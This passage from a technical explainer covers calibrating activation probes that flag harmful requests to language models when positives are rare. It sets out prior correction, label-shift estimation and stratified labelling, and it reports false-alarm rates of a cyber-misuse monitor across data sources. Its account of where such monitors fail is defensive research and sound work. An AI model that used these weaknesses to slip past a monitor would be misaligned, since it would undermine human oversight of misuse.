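With only one score, however, a developer can handle a curved relationship without retraining, by calibrating the score with a flexible curve and then shifting the prior. The result of Sun and colleagues covers this procedure. Retraining can help only when the best weights w point in a different direction at the new base rate, because no adjustment to a single score can reproduce that change.

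Weighting also has a drawback with small samples. With 1,000 examples of each class in the running example, only one or two negatives score above 3. Each of these negatives would count 999 times as much as a positive, so the fit near the deployment boundary would depend almost entirely on them.

The choice between reweighting and shifting the intercept also matters when the probe is heavily regularised. A given penalty constrains a probe far more when positives are rare, so a penalty tuned on balanced data would shrink a reweighted probe's weights towards zero and leave all its outputs close to the base rate. The developer would have to tune the penalty again, whereas the intercept shift leaves the weights unchanged. Calibration on held-out data can scale up logits that the penalty has shrunk.

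Sipka, Sulc and Matas (2021), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Prior-Shift Adaptation*, compared the two approaches on image classifiers, with known base rates for every class. They either corrected a trained network's outputs or trained a new network on images sampled in the target proportions. The table gives accuracy on the target mix:

| Dataset and change in class mix | No correction | Corrected outputs | Retrained network |
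|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR100, balanced to skewed | 63.8% | 69.1% | 67.3% |
| CIFAR100, skewed to balanced | 31.7% | 34.1% | 22.4% |
| Places365, skewed to balanced | 25.1% | 33.0% | 25.0% |
| ImageNet, skewed to balanced | 34.3% | 37.3% | 30.0% |

Correcting the outputs gave the highest accuracy every time, although Sipka and colleagues retrained each network only once. The first row is the closest to a balanced probe in deployment, and the gap there is less than two percentage points. Calibrating that network before correcting its outputs raised the accuracy to 70.7%. In the other rows, retraining was worse than doing nothing, perhaps because it repeats the few images of rare classes so often that the network memorises them. A probe has far fewer parameters to retrain, so the differences would probably be smaller. Correcting the outputs would still be easier to update, because a new base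 rate changes only one number.

### Re-estimating the intercept from labelled cases

An operator with some labelled deployment cases can estimate the intercept shift directly. The operator keeps the probe's weights fixed and chooses the intercept that makes its probabilities on those cases add up to the number of positives among them. Eight labelled videos were enough to correct Ben-Ami and colleagues' video probe this way, but positives were common in their test sets.

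When positives are rare, their number determines how precise the estimate is. The standard error of the new intercept is about

1 / √(Σ p(1−p))

where the sum runs over the labelled cases and p is the corrected probability. Nearly all negatives have a p close to zero and add almost nothing. In the running example at a base rate of 0.001, the standard error comes to about 1.15/√k for k positives:

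| Positives labelled | Random cases needed | 95% margin in log-odds | As a factor in the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10,000 | ±0.7 | 2.0 |
| 30 | 30,000 | ±0.4 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 100,000 | ±0.2 | 1.25 |

Ten positives are enough to remove most of an intercept error of 6.9, but not to distinguish a probability of 30% from one of 45%. A random sample of only 1,000 cases has a 37% chance of containing no positives. In that case, the fitted intercept would fall without limit and every probability would go to zero.

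The error bound of Sun and colleagues also depends on the rarer class, because the part that comes from the target sample shrinks in proportion to the expected number of positives in that sample. For their guarantee to hold with 90% probability at a base rate of 0.001, the target sample needs about 137,000 labelled cases, or 137 expected positives. The constants in such proofs are conservative, so most operators would need fewer.

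Labelling high-scoring cases first finds positives faster, but the estimate is only valid if each case is weighted by the inverse of its chance of selection. For example, an operator might label every case above some score and a random 1% of the rest. Each positive found in that 1% would then count as 100, so a single one could change the estimate a great deal.

Re-estimating the intercept removes a constant error in the logit, whatever its cause, but not a wrong slope, which takes more positives to estimate.

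### How much a wrong base rate matters

Operators often know the base rate only roughly. If their figure is wrong by a factor of three, every corrected log-odds is wrong by ln 3, or about 1.1. The effect on the probability depends on the output:

| Balanced output | Corrected for π = 0.03% | Corrected for π = 0.1% | Corrected for π = 0.3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.3% | 0.9% | 2.6% |
| 0.99 | 2.9% | 9.0% | 23% |
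| 0.999 | 23% | 50% | 75% |
| 0.9999 | 75% | 91% | 97% |

Low probabilities change by nearly the full factor of three, and those near 50% change by the most percentage points.

A wrong base rate often harms decisions less than the table suggests. Suppose that the true base rate in the running example is 0.1% and that a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm. An operator who believes the base rate is 0.3% will set the threshold too low and get about 3,800 false alarms per million cases instead of 1,200, but will also miss 370 positives instead of 514. The total loss is 18% higher than at the best threshold. If the operator believes the base rate is 0.03%, the loss is 10% higher.

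Even a poor guess at the base rate is usually better than no correction. When the true base rate is one in a thousand, any guess between about one in a million and one in two leaves a smaller error in the log-odds than the uncorrected probe. A guess near the bottom of that range would still be dangerous, because the operator would ignore nearly every positive.

### Reporting a likelihood ratio

A developer whose users have different base rates can report the log likelihood ratio, which excludes the prior. Each user then adds ln(π/(1−π)), where π is the base rate in their own traffic. If the base rate is unknown at training time, Elkan considers it reasonable to train on equal shares of positives and negatives and apply the theorem later.

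Speaker recognition has long kept the likelihood ratio separate from the prior odds. A system compares two recordings and reports how much more probable their similarity is if they share a speaker than if they don't. The prior odds come from the application, such as a bank checking a customer's voice or a court weighing other evidence. C_llr, a standard measure in the field, is the cross-entropy in bits with equal total weight on the two classes. A probe trained on balanced data minimises the same quantity, apart from any penalty on its weights, so its logit already estimates the log likelihood ratio and needs only calibration.

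An output of 0.9, for example, becomes a likelihood ratio of 9, or a log likelihood ratio of 2.2. If one in a thousand of a user's cases is positive, the probability is 0.9%. If another user runs the probe only on accounts that have already raised suspicion, and one in ten of those is positive, the same output means a probability of 50%. The published score stays valid if either base rate changes.

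This requires calibration to be accurate over more of the scale, because different users will act on different parts of it. A user with very rare positives depends on likelihood ratios in the hundreds or thousands, and few negatives in a balanced test set score high enough to check those ratios. The ratio also depends on which negatives the developer used. A score that is nine times as common among harmful requests as among ordinary ones may be only twice as common among harmful requests as among crime fiction. A user whose traffic is mostly crime fiction would then get the wrong probability even with the right prior.

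## Can the deployment base rate be estimated without labels?

Under label shift, the scores of unlabelled deployment cases are a mixture of two known distributions, one for positives and one for negatives. The share of positives in that mixture is the base rate, so in principle an operator can estimate it without labels. But when one case in a thousand is positive, a small error in the assumed distributions can change the estimate several-fold. Labelling a few thousand deployment cases, chosen by score, gives a much more reliable estimate.

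Counting a probe's flags does not give the base rate when positives are rare. A probe with a TPR of 95% and an FPR of 1% flags 1.094% of cases when the base rate is 0.1%, because nearly all its flags are false alarms. Methods for correcting this count either adjust the probe's probabilities repeatedly or use its measured error rates.

### Expectation-maximisation

Saerens and colleagues, whose correction for a known base rate appeared in the previous section, also proposed a way to estimate an unknown one. Their expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm has four steps:

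1. Start with the training base rate, which is 0.5 for a balanced probe.
2. Correct every output to the current estimate of the base rate.
3. Average the corrected probabilities. The average is the new estimate.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimate stops changing.

The true base rate is a stopping point because calibrated probabilities average to the share of positives. Here are three rounds on five invented outputs:

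| Balanced output | Round 1 (π = 0.5) | Round 2 (π = 0.36) | Round 3 (π = 0.29) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.78 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.29 |
| 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| Average | 0.36 | 0.29 | 0.25 |

A fourth round gives 0.23, and the estimate settles at about 0.20. (Five cases are far too few for a useful estimate.)

The algorithm is climbing towards the π that makes the observed scores most probable. For a balanced probe, that π maximises

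Σ ln(1 − π + π·r)

where the sum runs over the deployment cases and r = s/(1−s) is the likelihood ratio implied by the output s. Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar (2020), in *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation*, prove that this function is concave. The algorithm therefore can't get stuck on a lower peak, and any standard optimiser would find the same answer.

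The loop can converge slowly when positives are rare. In the running example, where negatives follow N(0,1) and positives follow N(3,1), with a base rate of 0.001, each round near the solution removes only about a quarter of the remaining error. If the loop starts at 0.5 and stops too early, its estimate will be too high.

### Inverting the confusion matrix

The other approach starts from the flag rate, the share of all deployment cases that the probe flags:

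flag rate = π·TPR + (1−π)·FPR

Solving for π gives

π = (flag rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen estimate and use it to work out how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Lipton and colleagues trace the idea back to a 1966 epidemiology paper. The developer measures TPR and FPR on held-out labelled data, and under label shift both stay the same in deployment. The estimate does not use the probe's probabilities, so miscalibration does not affect it.

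Lipton and colleagues use a version for any number of classes. On held-out data, they measure the share of cases that the classifier assigns to class i and that really belong to class j, for every i and j. These shares form the confusion matrix. The unknowns are the weights w, each of which is a class's share in deployment divided by its share in training. For the probe above, tested on balanced data, the equations are

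0.475·w₁ + 0.005·w₀ = 0.01094

0.025·w₁ + 0.495·w₀ = 0.98906

where w₁ is the weight for positives and w₀ the weight for negatives. The right-hand sides are the shares of deployment cases that the probe flags and doesn't flag. The solution is w₁ = 0.002 and w₀ = 1.998. Positives made up half of the held-out data, so their share in deployment is 0.5 × 0.002, or 0.1%. A "soft" variant uses average output probabilities instead of counts of decisions.

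The method fails if the classifier cannot tell two classes apart, because the equations then have no unique solution. Lipton and colleagues also prove an error bound that grows with the weights. With two classes, balanced training data keeps both weights below 2, whatever the deployment base rate. If positives made up only 0.1% of the training data and half the deployment data, their weight would be 500. Lipton and colleagues therefore recommend balancing the training data when the deployment shares are unknown.

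The solution can be erratic when data is limited. Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2019) proposed a regularised version, RLLS, which penalises weights far from 1. A weight of 1 means that the class is as common in deployment as in training, so for a balanced probe the penalty pulls the estimated base rate towards 50%. If the true rate is 0.1% and the penalty moves the estimate 1% of the way to 50%, the result is about 0.6%, six times the true rate.

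### Why EM needs calibrated inputs

EM treats the probe's outputs as correct, so it cannot detect overconfidence. *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* (Garg, Wu and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with two equally common classes that follow N(−1,1) and N(1,1). The classifier in this example reports only which side of zero a case falls on, with a fixed confidence. It is right about 84% of the time for either class.

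Suppose instead that the classifier's stated confidence is 90% and only 1% of deployment cases are positive. It will classify about 16.5% of cases as positive. At that confidence, EM attributes only about 10 percentage points of this to false positives and the rest to true positives, so it estimates a base rate of 8.2%. With only two possible outputs, EM gives the same answer as the Rogan–Gladen formula, except that it uses the error rates implied by the classifier's confidence instead of the measured ones.

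Garg and colleagues prove that EM converges to the true class shares if the classifier is calibrated on the training distribution and its soft confusion matrix is invertible. Their bound on EM's error has one part that shrinks as the number of deployment cases grows, and a second part that is proportional to the calibration error and does not shrink with more cases.

Miscalibration can distort the estimated base rate even more when positives are rarer. Suppose the probe in the running example doubles every likelihood ratio, so its logits are too high by 0.7. At a true base rate of 0.1%, EM would converge to about 0.77%. If the probe halved every likelihood ratio instead, EM would converge to about 0.013%. Both estimates are off by a factor of nearly eight.

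### Bias-corrected calibration

Temperature scaling, a popular way to calibrate neural networks, divides all the logits by one constant. This can correct overconfidence but not a constant error in the logits. Alexandari and colleagues found that it often left a class's average predicted probability different from the class's actual share. They therefore add a separate constant for each class, a method they call bias-corrected temperature scaling. With two classes, this is the same as Platt scaling, so a developer who has already calibrated a probe with Platt scaling doesn't need to add this correction.

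EM also needs a value for the training base rate. Alexandari and colleagues recommend the classifier's average prediction on held-out data from the training distribution, rather than the share of positives among the labels. They prove that, given enough data, only this choice ensures that EM leaves the base rate unchanged when deployment has the same distribution as training.

In one of their tests, a classifier graded photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease, and the share of healthy eyes rose from 73% to 90%. With temperature scaling, adapting the classifier with EM raised accuracy by 2.1 percentage points when they estimated the training shares from average predictions, but lowered it by 92 points when they calculated those shares from the labels. With bias-corrected calibration, accuracy rose by 3.7 points either way.

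Zhang, Batista and Kanhere (2026), in *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update*, found instead that label shares gave lower errors than average predictions on two other image datasets when the classifier was uncalibrated or calibrated only by temperature scaling. A probe's developer can avoid this question by fitting an intercept, which makes the average prediction equal the share of positives in the calibration data.

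Average predictions are also a weak substitute for proper calibration. In the running example with doubled likelihood ratios, the average prediction on balanced data is 0.534. Using that figure instead of 0.5 lowers the EM estimate from 0.77% to about 0.53%, which is still five times the true rate.

### How the methods compare

Alexandari and colleagues compared EM with the method of Lipton and colleagues and with RLLS. On CIFAR10, a set of small photographs in ten equally common classes, they drew random class shares for the test data. The table gives the median squared error of the estimated weights, multiplied by 1,000, for the most extreme shifts and the largest samples (8,000 images each for calibration and testing):

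| Calibration | EM | Confusion matrix (soft) | RLLS (soft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.95 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| Temperature scaling | 6.93 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| Bias-corrected | 0.22 | 1.04 | 0.93 |

EM went from the worst method to the best once the calibration included class constants. The ranking was similar on most of the other tests, but RLLS beat EM on CIFAR100, which has a hundred classes, when the shift was mild and the samples were large.

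Garg and colleagues also found EM more accurate, with squared errors 2 to 10 times lower depending on the shift. To find out why, they ran EM on a version of the classifier that kept only the information in the confusion matrix. EM's errors were then about the same as those of Lipton and colleagues' method. Its advantage therefore comes from using the classifier's full range of outputs, whereas in a confusion matrix, a barely flagged case counts the same as an obvious positive.

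Suppose the running example has a million unlabelled cases, 1,000 of them positive, and the class distributions are known exactly. EM would estimate the base rate with a standard error of about 6% of its value. The Rogan–Gladen estimate would have a standard error of 29% with a threshold of 1.50, but only 8% with a threshold of 3.80, where most flagged cases are positive. Labelling all million cases would give 3%, so unlabelled scores would be very informative if the class distributions were known exactly.

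### Newer methods and streaming data

LEIP, a method from Zhang and colleagues, first counts the predicted classes of the cases with the most confident predictions. It then goes through the remaining cases from most to least confident, corrects each prediction using the class shares counted so far, and adds the most likely class to the count. Finally, it corrects all the predictions using the resulting shares and counts the classes again.

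On CIFAR10 with bias-corrected calibration and 2,500 validation images, the average squared error (multiplied by 1,000) under the most extreme shifts was 2.07 for LEIP, 3.16 for EM and 4.66 for RLLS. Without calibration, LEIP and EM were much worse than RLLS.

LEIP is a poor fit for rare positives because it counts only each case's most likely class. In the running example at a base rate of 0.1%, even with the correct base rate in its final pass, LEIP would count only scores above 3.80 as positive. It would therefore count about 284 positives in a million cases instead of 1,000. Its assumption that the classifier is confident and right about most cases holds for negatives, but not for most positives.

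Zhang and colleagues also report that, under the most extreme shifts, adapting a classifier to its estimated class shares raised accuracy slightly but substantially reduced average recall across classes. A probe's recall falls in the same way when its operator lowers the assumed base rate but leaves the threshold at 0.5.

Deployment traffic arrives continuously, and its base rate may change. A simple online form of EM corrects each new case with the current estimate, then moves the estimate slightly towards the result:

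new π = (1−η)·π + η·p

Here p is the corrected probability and η is a small number that sets how quickly old cases lose weight in the estimate. Lipton and colleagues point out that lengthening any such window makes the estimate less noisy but also less current. This trade-off is much harsher when positives are rare. At a base rate of 0.1%, a window of 10,000 cases contains about ten positives, and even an ideal estimator in the running example would have a standard error of about 64% of the base rate.

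Hu and Barria (2025), in *Bayesian-based Online Label Shift Estimation with Dynamic Dirichlet Priors*, developed a more elaborate version. It combines EM with a prior distribution over the class shares, which it adjusts as data arrives. They tested it on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, with a classifier trained on very unequal class shares. The table gives the KL divergence between the estimated and true shares, which is zero for a perfect estimate, in the most unbalanced test:

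| Method | KL divergence | Accuracy after correction |
|---|---|---|
| Plain EM | 1.584 | 46.0% |
| Confusion matrix | 0.351 | 50.9% |
| RLLS | 0.967 | 45.8% |
| Hu and Barria, all data at once | 0.180 | 52.8% |
| Hu and Barria, online | 0.224 | 52.2% |

Hu and Barria describe no separate calibration step, which may be why plain EM did so badly. Their online estimates settled after about 10,000 images on ImageNet and 1,500 to 2,000 on CIFAR100. A constant in the method controls how quickly the estimates settle, and faster settings are less accurate.

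The published online rule would not work unchanged for a probe with rare positives. Hu and Barria's formula for processing all the data at once subtracts one case from each class's estimated count, which hardly matters over thousands of cases. The online formula subtracts one from each class for every new case. At a base rate of one in a thousand, it would subtract about a thousand positives for each one that arrived, and the estimate would fall to zero. The simple moving average above does not have this problem.

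### Why rare positives are the hard case

At a base rate of 0.1%, the probe with a TPR of 95% and an FPR of 1% has a flag rate of 1.094%, of which true positives contribute only 0.095 percentage points. The Rogan–Gladen estimate has to recover that small contribution by subtracting the false alarms, so it is very sensitive to the assumed FPR:

| Assumed TPR | Assumed FPR | Estimated base rate |
|---|---|---|
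| 95% | 0.9% | 0.21% |
| 95% | 1.0% | 0.10% |
| 95% | 1.1% | −0.006% |
| 90% | 1.0% | 0.11% |

An error of a tenth of a percentage point in the FPR doubles the base rate estimate or makes it negative, while an error of five points in the TPR barely changes it.

Few test sets can measure an FPR that precisely. With 1,000 negatives, the standard error of a 1% FPR is 0.31 percentage points. This produces a standard error of 0.33 points in the estimated base rate, which is more than three times the true base rate. Reducing that error to a fifth of the true base rate would take about 280,000 labelled negatives that resemble deployment traffic.

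A higher threshold makes the estimate less sensitive to relative errors in the FPR. In the running example, if the assumed FPR is 10% too low, the estimate at a threshold of 1.50 is too high by nearly eight times the true base rate. At 3.80, it is only 3% too high. But the FPR at 3.80 is about 7 in 100,000, so measuring it to within 10% would take about 1.4 million negatives.

Negative estimates are common in practice, according to Sipka and colleagues. In their example, a classifier is right 80% of the time for each of two classes. If it assigns every test case to the first class, solving the equations gives a share of 4/3 for that class and −1/3 for the other. Lipton and colleagues set negative weights to zero. Sipka and colleagues instead look for the most probable class shares among those that are possible. With two classes, this also sets a negative estimate to zero.

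An estimated base rate of zero means only that there are too few positives to distinguish from false alarms. Using zero in the prior correction would stop the probe from ever flagging anything. An operator could instead use the upper end of a confidence interval, as long as the interval accounts for uncertainty in the FPR.

Published benchmarks provide little evidence about base rates near 0.1%. The lowest share Alexandari and colleagues set for a class was 1%, in tests with ten classes. In their CIFAR10 test with that share, the best squared error was 0.00036, which corresponds to a typical error of about 0.19 percentage points in a class's share. That would be tolerable for a class at 1%, but it is nearly twice a base rate of 0.1%. The error for the rare class alone may have been smaller, since the figure is an average over all ten classes.

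None of these studies tests a two-class detector at one positive in a thousand. Garg and colleagues tested two classes with one at 1%, but they used simulated data and exact probabilities, so there was no miscalibration. Zhang and colleagues drew class shares at random, and some were 0.3% or less. The average share in a 1,000-class dataset such as ImageNet is 0.1%. But Zhang and colleagues average their errors over all the classes, and the KL divergence weights each class by its true share, so a large relative error for one rare class would barely affect either measure.

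### Labelling a sample chosen by score

An operator who can label some deployment cases doesn't need to assume an FPR. As with re-estimating the intercept, labelling high-scoring cases at a higher rate finds more positives than a simple random sample. In stratified sampling, the operator divides the cases into groups (strata) by the probe's output, labels a random sample from each, and scales up the results:

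estimated base rate = Σ (N_h/N) · (k_h/n_h)

Here N is the total number of cases, N_h the number in stratum h, n_h the number labelled there and k_h the number of those that are positive. The standard error is

√( Σ (N_h/N)² · p_h(1−p_h)/n_h )

where p_h is the share of positives in the stratum. The probe doesn't need to be calibrated, because its output only decides which stratum a case belongs to.

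Suppose that an operator labels 3,000 of the million cases in the running example and gets these invented but typical results:

| Balanced output | Cases | Labelled | Positives found | Estimated positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.99 | 1,702 | 200 | 57 | 485 |
| 0.5 to 0.99 | 65,971 | 1,200 | 8 | 440 |
| Below 0.5 | 932,327 | 1,600 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 3,000 | 65 | 925 |

The estimated base rate is 0.093%, close to the true 0.1%. The stratified design has a standard error of about 260 positives, or 26% of the true number. Simple random sampling would have a standard error of about 580 with 3,000 labels, and would need about 15,000 to match the stratified design. The allocation of labels here is close to the best one, which gives each stratum a number proportional to N_h·√(p_h(1−p_h)).

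The formula understates the uncertainty in the lowest stratum. It gives a standard error of zero there because the operator's sample contained no positives, although about 67 of the stratum's cases are positive. From the labels alone, the 95% upper limit on the share of positives is about 3 in 1,600, or 1,750 positives in the whole stratum. The formula's overall standard error is only 164 and reflects uncertainty from just the upper two strata.

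The operator can estimate the total number of positives by dividing the number above a threshold by the probe's TPR on the test data. At a threshold of 0.5 the TPR is 93.3%, so 925 positives above it imply about 991 in total, with a standard error of about 176. This assumes that positives in deployment score like those in the test data. It requires no assumption about negatives, because the operator has counted the positives among the flagged cases directly and has no false alarms to subtract.

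Labelling errors can still ruin the estimate. If labellers mislabel one negative in a thousand as positive, they will add about 1,000 false positives to the scaled-up total on average, roughly doubling it. Most of the excess would come from the lowest stratum, where each labelled case stands for 583 others. A second person could quickly check every apparent positive there, because there should be very few.

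## When does correcting the prior fail?

Correcting the prior assumes that the probe is calibrated on balanced data and that positives and negatives each look the same in deployment as in training. Calibration often fails when a probe has many weights and few training examples, but a developer can detect and repair this with held-out data from the training mix. A change in what the positives or negatives look like is harder to repair, because the developer needs information about the deployment data.

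### Too many weights for the data

Sur and Candès (2018), in *A Modern Maximum-Likelihood Theory for High-dimensional Logistic Regression*, studied logistic regression when the number of weights is a fixed fraction of the number of examples. In one simulation, they fitted an unpenalised model with 800 inputs to 4,000 examples, which satisfies a common rule of thumb of five examples per weight. The fitted weights were still about 1.5 times their true size on average. With half as many inputs, they were about 1.17 times their true size. The inflation also grows with how strongly the inputs predict the label.

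The cause is overfitting. Chance patterns in the training examples make the classes look easier to separate than they are, which inflates the weights. The weights also pick up random errors, which make the outputs even more overconfident than the factor of 1.5 suggests. The constants Sur and Candès report for the first simulation imply that only about 85% of cases with an output of 99% are positive, and about 70% of cases with an output of 90%.

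When a probe can separate its training classes perfectly, only a penalty or early stopping keeps its logits finite. If the labels are random, perfect separation is possible once the number of weights exceeds half the number of examples. Wu and Wei's linear probe has 3,584 weights, so it could separate random labels on up to about 7,000 examples. When the inputs predict the label, perfect separation is possible with even more examples.

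*Optimal and Provable Calibration in High-Dimensional Binary Classification* (Li and Sur, 2025) relates the miscalibration to the angle between the fitted weights and the true ones. When the angle is larger, the score is less informative about the true logit, so the calibrated probabilities have to be closer to the average. In the simulation with 800 inputs, the angle is about 32 degrees.

Li and Sur also prove that Platt scaling, which fits a new slope and intercept, can fix the problem. Given enough held-out data, it produces the best probabilities possible from any function of the probe's score. The proof assumes normally distributed inputs and a probit curve, which resembles the sigmoid except at the extremes, but a correction for rare positives depends on those extremes. At a logit of 6.9, the sigmoid gives the negative class a probability of 1 in 1,000, while the matching probit curve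 gives it about 1 in 130,000. The theorem therefore offers little assurance about the scores that matter most when one case in a thousand is positive.

### A worked example with doubled logits

Suppose the probe in the running example, where negatives follow N(0,1) and positives N(3,1), outputs logits twice as large as they should be. On balanced data this fault looks minor, because AUROC is unchanged and the ECE is only about 0.035.

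Doubling a logit squares the likelihood ratio r that it implies. At a base rate of 0.001, the correct odds are r/999, but the prior correction now gives r²/999. The table shows the result, along with what happens if the operator instead re-estimates the intercept from plenty of labelled deployment cases:

| Correct probability on balanced data | True probability at π = 0.001 | Doubled logits, prior shifted | Doubled logits, intercept re-estimated |
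|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.9% | 7.5% | 0.1% |
| 99% | 9% | 91% | 11% |
| 99.9% | 50% | 99.9% | 93% |

After the prior shift, the probe's probabilities add up to more than 6,000 positives per million cases, but there are only 1,000. Re-estimating the intercept corrects the total, but the probabilities are then too low for weak evidence and too high for strong evidence. Halving the logits before shifting the prior gives the correct probability in every row.

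Solomon, Roquain and colleagues (2026), in *Selecting Informative Conformal Prediction Sets with an Optimized FCR-Controlled Approach*, derived a correction for new class shares that only adds a constant to each class's logit. It worked well on simulated data with two inputs and 10,000 training examples, where overfitting was unlikely. It was not enough on the CIFAR10 photographs, because the image classifier was miscalibrated even when the class shares had not changed, so they also rescaled the logits. In one test with equal class shares, their method had to identify individual animal classes. It found almost nothing using the raw probabilities but did very well after rescaling.

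### When deployment has different negatives

Label shift allows negatives to become more or less common, but the mix of negatives has to stay the same. Suppose that ordinary negatives follow N(0,1), while hard ones, such as harmless questions about computer security, follow N(1.5,1). A threshold of 2.33 flags 75% of positives, 1% of ordinary negatives and 20.4% of hard negatives. If a share h of the negatives is hard, then

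FPR = (1−h)·1% + h·20.4%

At a base rate of 0.1%, this gives:

| Share of negatives that are hard | FPR | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0% | 7.0% |
| 1% | 1.2% | 5.9% |
| 10% | 2.9% | 2.5% |
| 50% | 10.7% | 0.7% |
| 100% | 20.4% | 0.4% |

The prior correction is 6.9 in every row, because the base rate is the same.

The error varies with the score, so a different constant would not fix it. Suppose half the training negatives were hard, but only 1% of deployment negatives are. Even if the probe fits its balanced training data perfectly, the prior correction leaves its log-odds 0.4 too high at a score of 0, 0.7 too low at 1.5, and 2.5 too low at 3. At a score of 3, the corrected probability is 0.6%, while the true probability is 6.6%.

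Probes trained on matched pairs may make this kind of error on ordinary traffic. If a developer instead trains on easy negatives and users send hard ones, the probabilities at high scores will be too high. With enough labelled deployment cases, the developer could fit a curve from scores to probabilities, but the curve would become inaccurate if the mix of negatives changed again.

### The Iris Cyber Probe

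Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, measured how much false-alarm rates differ between data sources. Their Iris Cyber Probe uses the activations of Beam, a language model from the company Reflection AI, to detect requests for cyberattacks or help with them. The probe is a small network with about 350,000 parameters, and because it is recurrent, its score for each token also reflects earlier tokens. Alfano and colleagues divided sessions into chunks, had a language model label them, and gave harmful and benign chunks equal weight in training. They then set thresholds to flag at most 1% or 5% of benign validation sessions and kept them fixed for all later tests.

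On the main test set, the probe flagged 5.44% of benign sessions at the 5% setting, close to the target. The rates for individual sources were very different. The table also includes SWE-chat, a separate collection of 3,217 benign coding sessions:

| Source | Harmful sessions flagged, 5% setting | Benign sessions flagged, 1% setting | Benign sessions flagged, 5% setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic attacks and benign tasks | 97.8% | 0.21% | 2.48% |
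| Deployment data | 92.5% | 1.32% | 6.93% |
| Handshake (vendor) | 98.1% | 3.61% | 9.64% |
| Gray Swan (vendor) | 89.8% | 1.75% | 19.30% |
| SWE-chat | no harmful sessions | 0.09% | 0.56% |

Under label shift, the rates in each column would differ only by chance. The Gray Swan figure is very uncertain, since the percentages imply that the probe flagged 11 of only 57 benign sessions. But the gap between the synthetic and deployment data is nearly five standard errors. Session length is unlikely to explain the low rate on SWE-chat, because some sessions there ran to a million tokens, giving the probe many chances to raise a false alarm.

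The overall false positive rate of 5.44% therefore reflects the mix of benign sessions in this test set, about 53% of which came from deployment data and 41% from the synthetic campaign. Suppose one session in a thousand is harmful and the probe catches 92.5% of those. Its precision would be 1.3% if benign traffic resembled the deployment data and 14% if it resembled SWE-chat, even though the prior correction is the same in both cases.

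The false alarm rate also depended on the rest of the session. At the 5% setting, the probe flagged 21.0% of benign chunks in sessions that also contained harmful ones, but only 0.80% of chunks in wholly benign sessions. Labelling error probably explains some of this gap. Alfano and colleagues inspected the flagged chunks in harmful sessions and found that many labelled benign appeared to contain harmful content.

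### When the training positives are synthetic

Developers often have few real attacks and use a language model to write more. Suppose negatives follow N(0,1) and real positives follow N(3,1), but the synthetic positives are more blatant and follow N(4,1). A probe that fits the synthetic data has a balanced logit of 4x − 8, but the correct logit is 3x − 4.5. The probe's logit is too low by 1.5 at a score of 2 and too high by 0.5 at a score of 4, so adding a constant can't correct both. The developer would also measure a TPR of 95% at a threshold of 2.33, when the true figure is 75%. Artificial positives from SMOTE can cause the same kind of mismatch.

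Alfano and colleagues tested how well a probe trained on synthetic data works on data from other sources. They trained one version only on their synthetic campaign and another on a similar number of chunks from all sources. They scored each version by the area under the TPR curve for FPRs up to 10%, rescaled so that 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On synthetic sessions, the synthetic-only version scored 0.937 and the other 0.930. On deployment and vendor sessions, the synthetic-only version scored 0.698 and the other 0.836. The benign sessions also differed between sources, so the synthetic positives may not be the main cause of this gap.

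### When the label and another attribute shift together

If a developer can identify the groups whose shares change, the correction can take them into account. Sun, Ebrahimi and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond Invariance*, consider a label y, such as harmful or harmless, and an attribute z, such as whether a request concerns computer security. They assume that the shares of the combinations of y and z can change, but that the inputs within each combination stay the same. This is ordinary label shift with each combination treated as a class. Their method has four steps:

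1. Train a classifier to predict the combination of y and z, using logit adjustment so that it relies less on the correlation between them in the training data.
2. Calibrate it on held-out data from the training distribution with bias-corrected temperature scaling.
3. Run EM on unlabelled deployment data to estimate the share of each combination.
4. Correct the probabilities of the combinations to the estimated shares, using the recipe of Saerens and colleagues, and sum over the combinations with a positive label.

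Here is the final step for a score of 3 in the example with hard negatives, assuming that the deployment shares are known:

| Group | Training share | Probability in training mix | Deployment share | Probability in deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 50% | 85.6% | 0.1% | 6.6% |
| Hard negative | 25% | 13.9% | 1.0% | 21.3% |
| Ordinary negative | 25% | 0.5% | 98.9% | 72.1% |

The result for positives is now correct. The ordinary prior correction gave 0.6% because it scaled both groups of negatives by the same factor, even though hard negatives had become much rarer relative to ordinary ones.

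In one experiment, Sun, Ebrahimi and colleagues trained a classifier much like a linear probe, a logistic regression on 1,376 features that a pretrained model had extracted from chest X-rays. It predicted whether a patient had fluid around the lungs, which was strongly correlated with the patient's sex in the training data. They then tested it on 21 mixtures with different correlations. Without adaptation, AUROC fell steadily as the correlation moved away from its training value. Classifiers designed to ignore sex had a roughly constant AUROC. The adapted classifier did about as well as these classifiers when sex and disease were uncorrelated, and better otherwise.

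Without calibration, AUROC was lower and more variable, and estimated shares gave clearly worse results than the true ones. Miscalibration therefore seems to have harmed mainly the EM estimates of the shares.

Results on four other benchmarks were mixed. Average accuracy rose from 93.2% to 95.2% on Waterbirds, which has pictures of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds and had the largest change in shares. Accuracy changed little on two others and fell from 88.0% to 85.0% on CivilComments, where the task is to detect toxic comments and the attribute is whether a comment concerns a minority group. Sun, Ebrahimi and colleagues suggest that the unadapted model benefited on CivilComments because the most common combination in training was even more common in the test data.

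The method also needs attribute labels for training. In a preliminary experiment with about 94% of these labels missing, average accuracy stayed within one percentage point on three benchmarks but fell from 85.0% to 80.4% on CivilComments. Adding more attributes makes the assumption more plausible but also increases the number of combinations to learn and estimate.

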